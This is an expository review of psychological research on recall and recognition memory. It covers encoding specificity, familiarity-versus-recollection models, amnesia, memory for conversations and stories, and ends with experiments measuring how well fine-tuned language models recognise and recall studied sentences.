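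The idea of separate entries implies this difference between common and unusual names. A student who reads *Cooper* might think of a neighbor and leave the name uncircled, then think of the novelist when the description appears. A student who reads *Kierkegaard* will think of the philosopher or of nobody. Muter considered another explanation, in line with Tulving's views, that descriptions of people with unusual names never supplied a useful cue that the name itself lacked. That does not explain why common and unusual names should differ in this way.

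Muter's experiment has limits as an answer to Tulving. It tested general knowledge, so nobody had to remember when they had met a name, whereas Tulving and Watkins tested memory for a list that people had just studied. The common names were also harder to judge. Students circled 15% of the common foils but only 5% of the unusual ones, and d-prime was about 0.9 for common names and 1.5 for unusual ones. The difficulty of the names may explain some of the difference in recognition failure, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 35% and 1.4%.

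### Possible artifacts of the procedure

In 1974, Santa and Lamwers suggested that the evidence for encoding specificity might be an artifact of the experimental procedure. Several features of the procedure give reason to suspect this. Students in the early experiments did not know that the cues would change. In the 1973 experiment, people chose from lists they had written themselves, so the experimenters could not control the foils, and a cautious person might have circled very few words. People also had no reason to expect that free association would produce the words they had studied.

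Thomson and Tulving's third experiment removed some of the surprise by marking which cues were new, and strong cues still didn't help. Muter's test gave everyone the same foils, and people still failed to recognize about a third of the common names that they could recall. So neither surprise nor the self-written lists can explain recognition failure in general, although they might have made the 1973 difference larger.

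The delay between the two tests may also be a problem. When recall comes first, as it did in some early studies, people may lose confidence in a word before they see it again. Ozubko and colleagues removed the delay by having students judge whether each word was old or new as soon as they had typed it. The students first studied 24 words. They then had to type 48 words, either with no cues or with strong cues, half of which belonged to words that had not been on the list. They were asked to type a studied word if possible, and otherwise the first word that came to mind.

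When students had cues, they judged 22% of the studied words they had just produced to be "new". Without cues, they did this for 7%, and most students never did it. In a separate experiment, students made no old/new judgments and were told to type only words they remembered studying. They produced about as many studied words as before, so Ozubko and colleagues concluded that ordinary cued-recall tests also give credit for words people would not recognize.

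Some of those words were probably guessed, however. In earlier norms, people who had not studied anything gave the target in response to these strong cues 58% of the time, so a student who types *right* in response to *left* may not be remembering the list. Such guessing can't explain the 63% recall in the 1973 experiment, because people very rarely think of the target when they see a weak cue such as *whisky*.

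### Lost traces and the limits of arithmetic

Other critics have accepted the Tulving-Wiseman curve but questioned what it shows about memory. In 1979, Begg pointed out that people will neither recall nor recognize a word whose memory trace they have lost completely. This is enough to link the two scores even if nothing else connects them.

Suppose Ana studies a list of pairs and completely loses a sixth of them. Among the pairs she retains, she recognizes 72% of the words, and whether she recalls a word is unrelated to whether she recognizes it. She will then recognize five-sixths of 72%, or 60%, of the whole list. Leaving guesses aside, every word she recalls comes from a pair she retained, so she will recognize 72% of her recalled words. These numbers match the worked example above. For the curve to hold when she recognizes only 30% of the list, she would need to have lost about a quarter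 of it, and it makes sense that she would lose more of a harder list.

This explanation would make the curve much less interesting as a law of memory, but it doesn't solve the problem for the generate-and-recognize account, because Ana still fails to recognize 28% of the words she recalls. If anything, her example is stronger evidence against the account, because among the words she retained, recalling one makes her no more likely to recognize it.

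Douglas Hintzman argued in the early 1990s that the results fit the curve because arithmetic limits how far they can stray from it. *Mathematical constraints and the Tulving-Wiseman law* (1993), a reply that tests his argument against experimental data, summarizes it as also implying that results should stray most when people recall few words and when something makes them recall and recognize the same words.

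For example, if people recall 80 of 100 words and recognize 60, they must have recognized between 40 and 60 of the recalled words, or 50% to 75%, because at most 20 of the recognized words can be among those they failed to recall. The curve's prediction of 72% therefore can't be far wrong. If they recall only 30 words and still recognize 60, they may have recognized all of the recalled words or none.

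Muter's unusual names fit Hintzman's description of an exception. Students failed to recognize two of the unusual names they recalled, a rate of 1.4%, which implies that they recalled only about a quarter of these names. Recall and recognition were also strongly correlated, at 0.60. The common names are harder for Hintzman to explain. Muter's figures imply that students recalled a little over 40% of them, so the share of recalled names that they also recognized could arithmetically have been anything from 0% to 100%. The actual share was 65%, not far from the curve's prediction of 58%. Arithmetic can therefore explain part of the fit to the curve, but probably not all of it.

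It also can't explain away recognition failure. When people recall more words than they recognize, they must have failed to recognize some of the words they recalled. If people in the 1973 experiment recalled 63% of the targets they had written down, the same share as for the whole list, and recognized 24% of them, they recognized at most 38% of the ones they recalled.

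## Familiarity and recollection as parts of recognition

The generate-and-recognize account treats recognition as a single check on an item. Mandler (1980), in *Recognizing*, argued that an item can pass this check because it feels familiar or because the person recollects the earlier encounter with it. In his example, a bus passenger sees a man and is sure of having seen him before. The passenger wonders whether the man is someone from work or an actor, and eventually realizes that he is the butcher from the supermarket.

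In *The Butcher on the Bus*, MacLeod found that Charles Osgood had already told almost the same story in 1953, about a well-dressed man in a theater line who turns out to work at the meat market. In 1890, William James used the words "familiarity" and "recollection" for this kind of experience.

Mandler's formula for the chance that a person calls an item old is

P(recognized) = F + R − FR

where F is the chance that the item feels familiar enough and R is the chance that the person retrieves it. The last term avoids counting an item twice when both happen. Mandler considered the retrieval in recognition to be essentially the same as the retrieval in recall. Familiarity is different, because it is a response to an item that the person already has in front of them or in mind, and it can't bring a missing word back. Anything that damages recollection should therefore hurt recall badly, and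 recognition less, since people can still rely on familiarity.

This view makes recognition failure less surprising. To recall *water* from *whisky*, a person has to get from the cue to the target, but to recollect *water* in a recognition test, they have to get from *water* back to *whisky*. They may fail at this even if they can get from *whisky* to *water*. In one experiment with word pairs, people recognized 93% of the second words from which they could recall the first, and 42% of those from which they could not. The 42% is close to the 37% that Mandler estimated people would recognize from familiarity alone.

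In another experiment, people sorted words into categories of their own choosing. The number of categories they used predicted how many words they would recall, but was only weakly related to how many they recognized immediately afterwards. Five weeks later, it predicted recognition much better. Mandler concluded that familiarity fades faster than organization does, so people depend more on retrieval as time passes.

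Mandler also proposed an explanation for why people recognize rare words better than common ones. If people respond to the relative increase in familiarity from seeing a word on the list, the same exposure counts for more with a rare word. For example, if *frantic* has a baseline familiarity of 1 and *happy* has a baseline of 9, and one presentation adds 1, the new exposure makes up half of the total for *frantic* and a tenth for *happy*. But Mandler explained the higher false-alarm rate for common foils by their high baseline familiarity, and it is not obvious why people would judge studied words by the relative increase and foils by the total.

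### Jacoby's method for separating the two

An ordinary recognition test gives one score, which is not enough to work out both F and R. In 1991 Larry Jacoby published the process-dissociation procedure, which gets a second score from the same kind of test. *Response Bias and the Process-Dissociation Procedure* (Yonelinas and Jacoby, 1996) describes his first use of it. People read one list of words and then heard another. In the test they saw words from both lists mixed with new ones. Under the inclusion instructions, they had to say "old" to any word they had read or heard. Under the exclusion instructions, they had to say "old" only to words they had heard, and to reject any word they recollected reading.

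For a word that someone read, recollection and familiarity both lead to "old" in the inclusion test. In the exclusion test recollection leads to "new", so people wrongly accept a read word only if it feels familiar and they don't recollect it:

inclusion = R + (1 − R)F

exclusion = (1 − R)F

Subtracting the exclusion score from the inclusion score gives R, and dividing the exclusion score by 1 − R gives F. If people say "old" to 80% of the read words under inclusion and 30% under exclusion, R is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and F is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Out of 100 such words, people recollect 50, and 30 of the other 50 feel familiar. They say "old" to all 80 under inclusion, but only to the 30 familiar, unrecollected words under exclusion.

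An earlier experiment by Jacoby, Vera Woloshyn and Colleen Kelley, described in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, Balota's (2026) review of Jacoby's work, shows why he wanted to set familiarity and recollection against each other. Participants read aloud 40 names of people who were not famous, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and the experimenters then told them that none of these names were famous. Next they judged whether various names were famous. Those who had given the names their full attention were less likely to call an old name famous than a new nonfamous one. Those who had been listening for particular digits while they read were more likely to do so. Evidently the old names felt familiar to them, but they didn't recollect why. Weakening a single kind of memory would not easily push the two groups in opposite directions.

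Jacoby's estimates gave a similar result. Dividing attention during study lowered R and left F about the same. According to Balota, a 1997 review by Jacoby and colleagues covered 20 such comparisons, in which R changed by 0.24 on average and F by 0.002.

These estimates assume that recollection and familiarity are independent, meaning that a recollected word is no more or less likely than any other to feel familiar. This assumption has been the most disputed part of the method. In an invented example, people with full attention score 0.80 and 0.30, as above, and people with divided attention score 0.68 and 0.48. R falls from 0.5 to 0.2 whether or not the two processes are independent, but the change in F depends on the assumption.

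| Assumption | F, full attention | F, divided attention |
|---|---|---|
| Recollection and familiarity are independent | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Recollected words always feel familiar | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Recollected words never feel familiar | 0.30 | 0.48 |

So the same data could mean that divided attention leaves familiarity alone, reduces it or increases it.

Tim Curran and Douglas Hintzman found in 1995 that estimates of R and F were correlated, which they took as evidence against independence. Jacoby and Patrick Shrout replied that such correlations arise from averaging over words or people, whereas the method assumes independence for a single person responding to a single word. Curran and Hintzman also found that longer study raised R and, oddly, lowered F. Jacoby reproduced this result with their instructions, but it disappeared when he discouraged people from producing a word first and then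 checking whether they recognized it. This defense is reasonable, but it means the method works only when people approach the test in the right way.

### Remember/know judgments and confidence curves

In 1985 Endel Tulving suggested asking people how they recognized an item. After saying "old", a person says "remember" if they can bring back some detail of seeing the item, and "know" if it only seems familiar. John Gardiner found in 1988 that processing words for their meaning rather than their appearance increases "remember" responses and leaves "know" responses about the same.

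The procedure allows only one answer for each item, so a word that is both recollected and familiar counts as "remember". The share of "know" responses is therefore (1 − R)F, the same expression as Jacoby's exclusion score, and dividing it by 1 − R again gives F. With this correction, Yonelinas and Jacoby found that both R and F were higher when words appeared in the same size at study and test, in agreement with the estimates from Jacoby's procedure. Without it, familiarity would appear lower for these words, because people gave them more "remember" responses and fewer "know" responses.

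More evidence comes from curves that plot hits against false alarms. To draw one, researchers ask people to rate their confidence, usually on a scale of six or more points from "sure it was old" to "sure it was new". The first point on the curve includes only the surest "old" responses, the next adds slightly less sure ones, and so on. If familiarity for studied items and foils follows two bell curves with the same spread, plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) gives a straight line with a slope of 1. Yonelinas (1994), in *Receiver-Operating Characteristics in Recognition Memory*, reviewed experiments in which the slope was usually well below 1, often about 0.8.

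Yonelinas explained the lower slope by adding recollection, which he assumed either happens or doesn't. When it happens, the person is confident. It adds hits without adding false alarms, since nobody can recollect studying a foil. Suppose familiarity is weak, with a d-prime of 0.42, and people recollect a third of the studied words. Familiarity alone would give about 20% hits at a false-alarm rate of 10%. With recollection the hit rate is about 46%, and it would still be 33% if people were so strict that they made no false alarms. Recollection therefore raises the left end of the curve most and brings the slope down to 0.79. If people recollect two-thirds of the words, the slope falls to 0.58.

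Yonelinas tested this by having people study two lists and then asking whether each word had been in a particular list, which gives inclusion and exclusion scores. Shorter lists increased recollection, changed familiarity little and lowered the slope. Longer study time increased both recollection and familiarity and left the slope unchanged. The model predicts both results. In *Consciousness, Control, and Confidence*, Yonelinas (2001) reported that Jacoby's procedure, remember/know judgments and confidence curves gave almost identical estimates under standard conditions. This agreement is some evidence for the estimates, because the three methods make different demands on people. It is weaker evidence that recollection and familiarity are independent, because all three calculations assume they are.

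### One signal instead of two

Other psychologists think a single signal can explain recognition. The best-known model of this type is SAM (Search of Associative Memory), which Gary Gillund and Richard Shiffrin published in 1984. In SAM, a test word activates everything in memory associated with it, and the person says "old" if the total activation is above a cutoff. Recall uses the same associations but draws items from memory one at a time, with strongly activated items more likely to come up. The same factor can therefore affect recognition and recall differently even though memory stores only one kind of information, which answers some objections to the older strength account.

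Shiffrin and Mark Steyvers followed SAM with REM in 1997. In REM, the person compares the test word with each stored record, feature by feature, and works out the odds that it is old. A match on an unusual feature is stronger evidence than a match on a common one, and rare words have more unusual features. This could explain why people recognize rare words better and make fewer false alarms to them.

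Srivastava and Vul, in *A simple model of recognition and recall memory*, treat the two tests as opposite ways of querying the same memory. Recall means finding the items that went with a given list, and recognition means finding the list that went with a given item. Experiments nearly always have many items and only one or a few lists, so recognition has fewer possible answers. To test this, they showed 120 students sets of word pairs, some with more items than cues (for example, five items and three cues) and some with more cues than items. Recognition was better than recall when there were more items, and worse when there were more cues. In the recognition test, students judged whether a word had appeared with a particular cue, not whether it had appeared at all, so a general feeling of familiarity would have been less useful than usual. The experiment shows that the number of possible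 answers matters a great deal, but it doesn't rule out other influences.

A single-signal theory must also explain the slope of the confidence curves. John Wixted and others do this by dropping the assumption that studied items and foils vary equally in strength. Some words on a list get more attention than others, so studying strengthens them by different amounts, and their strengths end up more spread out than those of foils. A slope of 0.8 means that the standard deviation for studied items is 1.25 times that for foils. Under this unequal-variance model, the curves show only that studied items vary more in strength, and are not evidence of recollection. *Dual-process theory and signal-detection theory of recognition memory* (2007) states that both models describe the curves accurately, but only the two-process model provides estimates of recollection and familiarity. Researchers who have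 fitted both to ordinary recognition data have usually found that the unequal-variance model fits better.

Remember/know judgments can be explained in the same way if people respond "remember" when an item's strength is above a high cutoff and "know" when it is between that cutoff and a lower one. Anything that strengthens memories will then move some items from "know" to "remember", so "know" responses can become rarer even though no memory has weakened. This would explain the raw results with word size.

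*In Defense of the Signal Detection Interpretation of Remember/Know Judgments* (Wixted and Stretch, 2004) proposes that people combine recollection and familiarity into one overall strength before they decide. In Yonelinas's model, either one is enough on its own. The two sides also disagree about whether recollection is all-or-none. If it is, people who are less than highly confident about a detail should be guessing. If it comes in degrees, their accuracy should decline gradually with their confidence. *Recollection Is a Continuous Process* argues that it comes in degrees, which would undermine estimates of R that rely on a sharp threshold.

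Some researchers doubt that recollection and familiarity can be separated at all. Pratte and Rouder (2012) ran three experiments designed to separate them as much as possible, and analyzed the results without averaging over people or words. Their estimates of the two rose and fell together across conditions, and they concluded that a single process was the simpler explanation.

In a classic 1990 study, Gardiner and Rosalind Java reported that people gave more "remember" responses to words than to nonwords, but more "know" responses to nonwords than to words. This reversal is hard to explain with a single memory strength. However, *Revisiting the remember–know task* tried to replicate it and failed. The paper lists other evidence for two processes, including the curves and the speed of responses, but notes that each has been shown to often be consistent with a single process.

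Researchers who accept two processes disagree about Jacoby's view that familiarity is automatic. Oberauer (2018), in *On the Automaticity of Familiarity in Short-term Recognition*, had people classify a tone and then decide whether an item matched the one they had just seen at a certain place on the screen. Items that had appeared in a different place took longer to reject than new items, because they were familiar. If familiarity were automatic, people would have registered it while still busy with the tone, and the extra time would have shrunk when the tasks overlapped, but it did not shrink in any of the four experiments.

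### Patients with amnesia

People with amnesia from brain damage can be intelligent and hold a normal conversation but forget new events within minutes. If they have lost recollection and kept familiarity, their recall should suffer more than their recognition. Mandler noted some early signs of this. Patients who had seen the word *table* could not recall it and often failed to recognize it, but they were as good as healthy people at completing *ta-* with it. In a 1976 study by Felicia Huppert and Malcolm Piercy, patients with amnesia did very badly at saying whether they had seen something 10 minutes or 24 hours before.

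Comparing recall and recognition directly is harder, since patients may do worse on recall only because it is the more difficult test. In 1986 William Hirst and colleagues gave patients extra study time to bring their recognition up to the level of healthy people, and found that the patients' recall was still worse. But in 1992 Frank Haist, Arthur Shimamura and Larry Squire compared patients and healthy people over a range of delays and found that amnesia impaired recall and recognition about equally. Squire regards both as products of one memory system, which amnesia damages as a whole.

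Differences in where the patients' damage is may explain part of the conflict. The inner part of the temporal lobe contains the hippocampus and several surrounding areas, including the perirhinal cortex, and many patients have damage to both. In *Unpacking the Medial Temporal Lobe*, Yonelinas (2025) recounts that he expected patients with extensive damage to lose recollection and keep familiarity, but both had declined, recollection more than familiarity. His group next tested patients whose brains had been short of oxygen after cardiac arrest, which mainly affects the hippocampus. Their recollection was poor and their familiarity was normal. Because these patients had pacemakers, they could not have brain scans to confirm where the damage was. Later studies of patients with confirmed damage to the hippocampus found the same pattern, as did a study of rats, in which researchers can control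 the damage much better.

A patient known as NB had the opposite problem. Surgeons treating her epilepsy had removed her left perirhinal cortex but kept her hippocampus intact. Tests by several methods, including one that forced her to respond very quickly, showed that her familiarity was impaired but her recollection was not. Difficulty can't explain both patterns, because if recollection were just strong memory, damage should not impair weak memory and spare strong memory.

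A single patient is limited evidence for that conclusion, though Yonelinas cites later cases like hers. Squire and colleagues still hold that the hippocampus and perirhinal cortex each support both recollection and familiarity, and Peter Wais and colleagues reported evidence that the hippocampus supports familiarity too. Yonelinas no longer assigns each process to one region and now describes the regions as working together.

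### Older adults

Older people complain more often of forgetting names than of failing to recognize faces, and experiments show a similar difference. In *Age Differences in Recall and Recognition*, Craik and McDowd (1987) gave younger and older adults a cued-recall test and a recognition test while they did a separate reaction-time task. The older adults recalled less than the younger ones but recognized about as much. Recall also slowed responses on the other task more than recognition did, particularly for the older adults. Craik and McDowd concluded that recall takes more mental effort than recognition, and that older people can spare less of it.

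Jacoby's method suggests a more specific explanation. According to Balota, several studies using it have found that older adults have lower R but about the same F. The two explanations fit together if recollection is the effortful part of recognition and recall depends on it more than recognition does. The strength account can also explain a loss of recall without a loss of recognition, but not stable estimates of F. Those estimates, however, depend on the assumption that R and F are independent.

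### Where the dispute stands

The question has been hard to settle with behavioral experiments alone, partly because each theory has several versions that differ in their specifics, as *A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory* points out. Researchers have therefore also looked at brain recordings. Electrodes on the scalp have repeatedly picked up one signal over the middle of the forehead when people respond "know" and another, further back, when they respond "remember". *Electrophysiological analysis of signal detection outcomes emphasizes the role of decisional factors* still describes the matter as an intense debate, and attributes more of recognition to how people make the decision.

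Yonelinas and Wixted agree that people can use both familiarity and recollected details to recognize something. They disagree about whether people add the two together before deciding, and about whether recollection comes in degrees. Balota's review, published in January 2026, leaves this disagreement and the role of the hippocampus unresolved. Experiments like those of Pratte and Rouder support the stricter claim that only one kind of memory evidence exists, but that claim is difficult to reconcile with evidence from patients such as NB.

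## What people recall and recognize of stories and conversations

Most memory experiments use lists of words or pictures, where an answer either matches a studied item or doesn't. Stories and conversations are harder to score because people retell them in their own words, and someone could remember everything important in a conversation while repeating almost none of its sentences.

John Dean, a White House lawyer, testified in 1973 that President Nixon had said "a million dollars is no problem" about a blackmail demand. Tapes that surfaced later show that Nixon said "you could get a million dollars", eight days after the date Dean gave. Ulric Neisser compared the testimony with the tapes and concluded that Dean was wrong about many details but right about the fundamentals, as Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018) recount in *How We Remember Conversation*.

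People can forget the exact wording of a sentence within seconds. *The Accuracy of Mothers' Memories of Conversations With Their Preschool Children* (Bruck, Ceci and Francoeur, 1999) describes experiments in which people heard sentences such as "A wealthy manufacturer sought out the young inventor." On a recognition test, they chose a paraphrase about as often as the original, but they rarely chose a sentence in which the inventor sought out the manufacturer.

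Psychologists therefore usually score retellings by ideas. They divide a transcript into idea units, the smallest pieces that carry some information or feeling, and check whether the person recalls each one, in any wording. For example, Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering conversation in group settings*, gave a student credit for writing "Oh that's dope" when he had said "Oh damn." Two coders working separately on a sample of these conversations agreed 94% of the time on whether a person had recalled an idea.

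Recall scores depend heavily on the size of the unit counted. Bruck and her colleagues had 24 mothers question their preschool children about a play session they had not seen. Three or four days later, the mothers tried to recall the conversation. They produced about 27 utterances, or 5% of the 591 in an average conversation. But many of the original utterances were remarks like "OK" or repeated attempts to get an answer. When the researchers counted the separate details that the mothers had learned about the play session, the score rose to 35%. When they asked the mothers which activities the children had mentioned, the mothers named 66% of them, and "something about play dough" counted as a correct answer.

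### How much of a conversation people recall

In a 1984 study by Stafford and Daly, 128 people had unstructured seven-minute conversations and tried to recall them five minutes later. On average they recalled 10% of the ideas, with individuals ranging from 0% to 40%. Stafford, Burggraf and Sharkey (1987), in *Conversational memory*, also found that people recalled about 10% immediately, and only 4% a month later. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin report a range of 0% to 20% across studies, after delays of several minutes to several weeks.

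The figures were higher in the 2024 experiment, which involved 20 groups of three students. In each group, two students talked for five minutes about a topic such as favorite music while the third played computer chess nearby. They then swapped roles until every pair had talked. After watching a 20-minute video about astrophysics, the students took a surprise test, with ten minutes to write down everything they could remember of each conversation. They recalled 30% of the ideas they had expressed, 23% of those their partner had expressed, and 12% of those they had overheard while playing chess.

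The students left out far more than they got wrong. Excluding commentary, such as descriptions of what they had been thinking, 95% of the ideas they wrote down had come up in the conversation. When they named a speaker, they were correct about 96% of the time for conversations they had taken part in and 90% of the time for ones they had overheard.

Accuracy can be much lower than this. In a 1979 study by Ross and Sicoly, only 56% of the statements that people attributed to their partners three or four days later were accurate. The most common errors were things they had read before the conversation and inferences nobody had stated. Studies also disagree about whether accuracy falls with delay. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin conclude that people report less as time passes but stay about as accurate, because they leave out what they no longer feel sure of. Stafford and her colleagues, however,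 found that people were less accurate after a month and made more inferences.

Knowing about a memory test in advance doesn't reliably improve recall. Stafford and Daly found that people recalled more of a conversation if they expected a test, but a warning made no difference for the mothers in Bruck's study. Questioning a small child may have left the mothers little attention for memorizing.

People often remember their own words in a conversation better than their partner's. Ross and Sicoly found this, and so did Brown-Schmidt in an experiment with a one-week delay, but Benoit and Benoit did not.

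| Study | Delay | Own ideas or statements recalled | Partner's recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benoit and Benoit | 7 minutes | 15% | 17% |
| Brown-Schmidt and colleagues, groups of three | At least 20 minutes | 30% | 23% |
| Ross and Sicoly | 3–4 days | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Brown-Schmidt, earlier experiment | 1 week | 16.7% | 12.7% |

Other experiments have found that people remember material better if they produce it than if they only read or hear it, which would fit an advantage for one's own words. The 1987 study found that people recalled more of what their partner had said than of what they had said themselves. One suggested explanation for the disagreement is that people leave out their own remarks when recalling routine small talk because they think them too trivial to report.

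Two people can also have quite different memories of the same conversation. In the groups of three, both partners recalled the same idea only 12% of the time. Unrelated memories would have overlapped about 7% of the time (30% of 23%), so some ideas were evidently more memorable than others to both partners. The overlap was even smaller after a week in *MEMCONS*, a 2023 study of note-taking in which one member of each pair wrote a memo shortly after the conversation. The note-takers later recalled more details than their partners but were no more accurate, and only 4.7% of the details were recalled by both partners.

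### Recognizing the exact words

Recognition tests have shown that people sometimes remember the exact words of a conversation. Keenan, MacWhinney and Mayhew (1977), in *Pragmatics in memory*, tested people on sentences from a real lunchtime discussion. They found that memory depended on a sentence's interactional content, meaning what it conveys about the speaker's intentions, beliefs and attitude toward the listener. "Do you ever stop talking?" would have high interactional content, and "The library closes at six" would have very little. People remembered both the wording and the meaning of sentences with high interactional content very well, including jokes and insults. When sentences had low interactional content, people did not remember the wording and remembered the meaning less well.

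The result makes sense if people remember the wording when it matters. A paraphrase of a joke may not be funny, and a listener deciding whether a remark was an insult needs to know exactly how the speaker put it.

Kintsch and Bates gave students recognition and recall tests on a lecture. Two and five days afterwards, the students could distinguish the lecture's sentences from paraphrases, and they did best on jokes and asides. But when asked after five days to write down everything they remembered, including jokes and irrelevant material, they produced three or four sentences on average. The recognition test was hard because the paraphrases had the same meaning as the originals, but it still brought out memories that hardly appeared in free recall.

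Some details of a conversation are hard to remember even when reading a transcript of it. Bruck and her colleagues gave the mothers 20 passages from the transcripts of their own conversations and asked them to mark any errors. The researchers had altered 15 of the passages. Some alterations changed the meaning, for example by having the child mention a Santa Claus film that had never come up. Others kept the meaning but presented an answer the mother had drawn out with several questions as one the child had volunteered, or gave one speaker's words to the other. The mothers remembered the meaning of the conversations better than how the exchanges had gone.

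Their free recall had the same weakness. When they reported a remark in dialogue form and got its meaning right, they still got some other aspect wrong about a quarter of the time, mostly by confusing prompted statements with spontaneous ones. This matters in court because children's statements are less reliable when they come in response to repeated leading questions.

### Stories of different lengths

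Conversations vary so much that it's difficult to compare recall and recognition across them, but stories are easier to control. *Large-Scale Study of Human Memory for Meaningful Narratives* (Georgiou, Can and colleagues, 2024) tested how memory changes with story length, using eight first-person stories of 18 to 130 clauses. A clause here is the smallest piece of a story that helps tell it. Two stories came from published interviews, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 wrote the other six, modeled on real ones.

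About 200 people read each story online as it scrolled across the screen at a fixed speed, which took about a minute for the shortest stories and ten minutes for the longest. Half of them then typed out the story in as much detail as they could. The other half saw ten clauses, one at a time, and said whether each had been in the story. GPT-4 wrote the foils, the clauses that had not been in the story, to fit the story so that people could not reject them just for being off topic.

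GPT-4 also scored the recall test by checking each person's account for the content of every clause. Three of the researchers scored 30 accounts of another story by hand, and the share of people that GPT-4 credited with each clause correlated at 0.94 with their average. To estimate the share of clauses that people had retained, Georgiou and colleagues corrected the recognition scores for guessing:

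share retained = (hit rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

If people said "yes" to 80% of the real clauses and 20% of the foils, the formula would give (0.8 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 75%. Like the correction for multiple-choice tests, it assumes that people either remember a clause or guess, an assumption that Brady and colleagues dispute for memory in general.

The number of clauses recalled and the number retained both grew in proportion to the length of the story. In earlier work with random word lists, members of the same group found that recall grows more slowly than retention. People recall about √(3πM/2) words, where M is the number they retain, so someone who retains 16 words recalls about 9, and someone who retains 64 recalls only about 17. If clause recall stayed proportional to retention, someone who recalled 9 of 16 retained clauses would recall about 36 of 64.

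One reason for the difference may be that a story gives people an order to follow. They mostly recalled the clauses from beginning to end, while people recalling a random list jump back and forth. In the researchers' model, this jumping eventually leads them into a loop of words they have already recalled.

The evidence for a straight line is weaker for recall than for recognition. Only one story had more than 54 clauses, and some people who read it summarized several clauses in one. GPT-4 often credited them with every clause the summary covered. When Georgiou and colleagues instead counted the clauses people wrote, recall of the longest story fell well below the line. This count doesn't show whether people forgot the details or chose not to write them all out. The researchers expect more summarizing in longer stories, which would make clauses a poor unit for scoring.

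### Scrambling the stories

Georgiou and colleagues then put the clauses of four of the stories in random order and tested new groups of about 100 people on each. Recall fell sharply, but recognition was practically the same as for the intact stories.

A similar difference appeared across the clauses of the intact stories. Hit rates were less than 15 percentage points higher for the clauses that almost everyone recalled than for those that almost nobody recalled. Clauses closer in meaning to the story as a whole tended to be easier to recall, at least in the shorter stories. Georgiou and colleagues suggest that people may recognize the harder-to-recall clauses by familiarity, without recollecting them.

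The generate-and-recognize account is consistent with these results if scrambling makes clauses harder to find in memory but no harder to check. When Bower and colleagues scrambled their word lists, recognition got worse too, perhaps because students looked at fewer of the words. Scrolling text shows everyone each clause for the same time, which largely removes that problem and may be why recognition held up.

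People recalled the scrambled clauses in an order closer to that of the original story than to the order they had just read. Allowing for how much they had retained, they also recalled fewer items than people do from random word lists of the same size. Georgiou and colleagues think people may have left out clauses that did not fit a coherent account, since the instructions asked them to recall "the story", so some of the drop in recall may reflect what people chose to report. In an earlier experiment, Kintsch and colleagues scrambled whole paragraphs instead, and readers summarized the text as well as those who had read it in order.

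### A human baseline for conversation memory

The conversation studies provide a rough standard for free recall. A system that reproduced 30% of the ideas in a five-minute chat half an hour later, with few errors, would match what the students recalled of their own words. The standard is less useful for judging answers to specific questions, which researchers usually use to test AI systems on long dialogues. "Where does my sister live?" tests cued recall, and someone who left the sister out of a written account of the conversation might still answer it correctly.

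There is also no good figure for the share of an ordinary conversation that people can recognize. The recognition tests used selected sentences or altered passages, often with foils that closely resembled the originals. Georgiou and colleagues measured recall and recognition of the same clauses, but their participants read stories alone and took the test immediately. People who take part in a conversation remember it better than people who watch or listen to a recording, so testing volunteers who read transcripts would probably underestimate what the speakers remember.

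Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin describe the research on conversational memory as modest compared with that on eyewitness memory for events. Most of the conversations studied lasted less than half an hour, and the longest delays before testing were about a month. A friend or a personal assistant has to remember things from many conversations over months or years, in which plans change and the same subjects come up repeatedly. Memory for one short conversation is weak evidence of how well people do this.

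## Study-and-test experiments on language models

A researcher testing a language model's memory has to decide how the model will study. The researcher can train the model a little more on the study material, which changes its weights, and then test it without showing the material again, or put the material in the prompt and ask about it in the same context. Study by training is closer to an experiment on people. Study by prompt takes much less computation and works with any chatbot, but it makes the test open-book.

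### Sentences studied by training

Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, used the training design on 19 models, the largest with 13 billion weights. The study list was 600 sentences from blog posts too recent to be in the models' original training data, and the foils were another 600 sentences from the same blogs. Both list sizes came from Shepard's 1967 test of people's memory for sentences.

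The recognition test used loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the words of a text. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so a sentence should have a lower loss after study. In each trial, Orhan compared the loss on a studied sentence with the loss on a foil, and counted the trial as correct if the studied sentence had the lower loss. This is a two-choice test that uses loss as a measure of familiarity, without asking the model a question.

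In the recall test, which psychologists would call cued recall, the model received the first half of a studied sentence and had to write the rest. The score measured how much of the whole sentence matched the original, so a model that got none of the second half right would score about 0.5, and one that got all of it right would score 1.

| Times studied | Recognition | Recall of ordinary sentences | Recall of random words or letters |
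|---|---|---|---|
| Once | Very high in almost all models | Far from perfect | Far from perfect |
| Twice | Near perfect | Very high in the best models | Near chance |
| Three times | Near perfect | Near perfect in most models | High in the best models |

After one exposure, every model beat the 88% that people scored on Shepard's sentences. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because Orhan searched for the training settings that gave the best memory scores and read the loss directly, whereas people in Shepard's experiment had to judge which sentence they had seen.

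Closer foils made the recognition test only a little harder. Accuracy stayed very high when the foils were paraphrases of the studied sentences or differed from them by a single synonym, such as *duty* for *obligation*. The synonym result may overstate memory, because a blogger's own wording is often more natural than a version with one word swapped, so the original could have had the lower loss before the model studied it.

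The models also recognized sequences of 25 random words. After one exposure, the loss on these sequences went from higher to lower than the loss on unseen ordinary sentences. Part of this change was a general shift toward random words, because studying them also raised the loss on ordinary sentences. But the models did very well even when the foils were other random sequences, where such a shift could not help.

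### Losing recall and keeping recognition

Orhan then took one model, GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and had studied the sentences three times, and trained it further on sentences from news articles. Recall of the original sentences fell sharply within about ten updates (adjustments of the weights), then declined slowly. After 100,000 updates, the model could still complete some of them almost perfectly. Recall of random words and letters fell to chance after about ten updates.

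The model could still tell studied sequences of random words from unstudied ones long after it could no longer reproduce them. Its recognition of random material dropped sharply only when the foils were ordinary sentences, which makes sense because the news articles were training the model to expect such sentences.

Orhan compares the recall curve, which drops steeply and then has a long tail, to results from studies of people's very long-term memory. These include the study by Bahrick and colleagues, in which recognition also outlasted recall.

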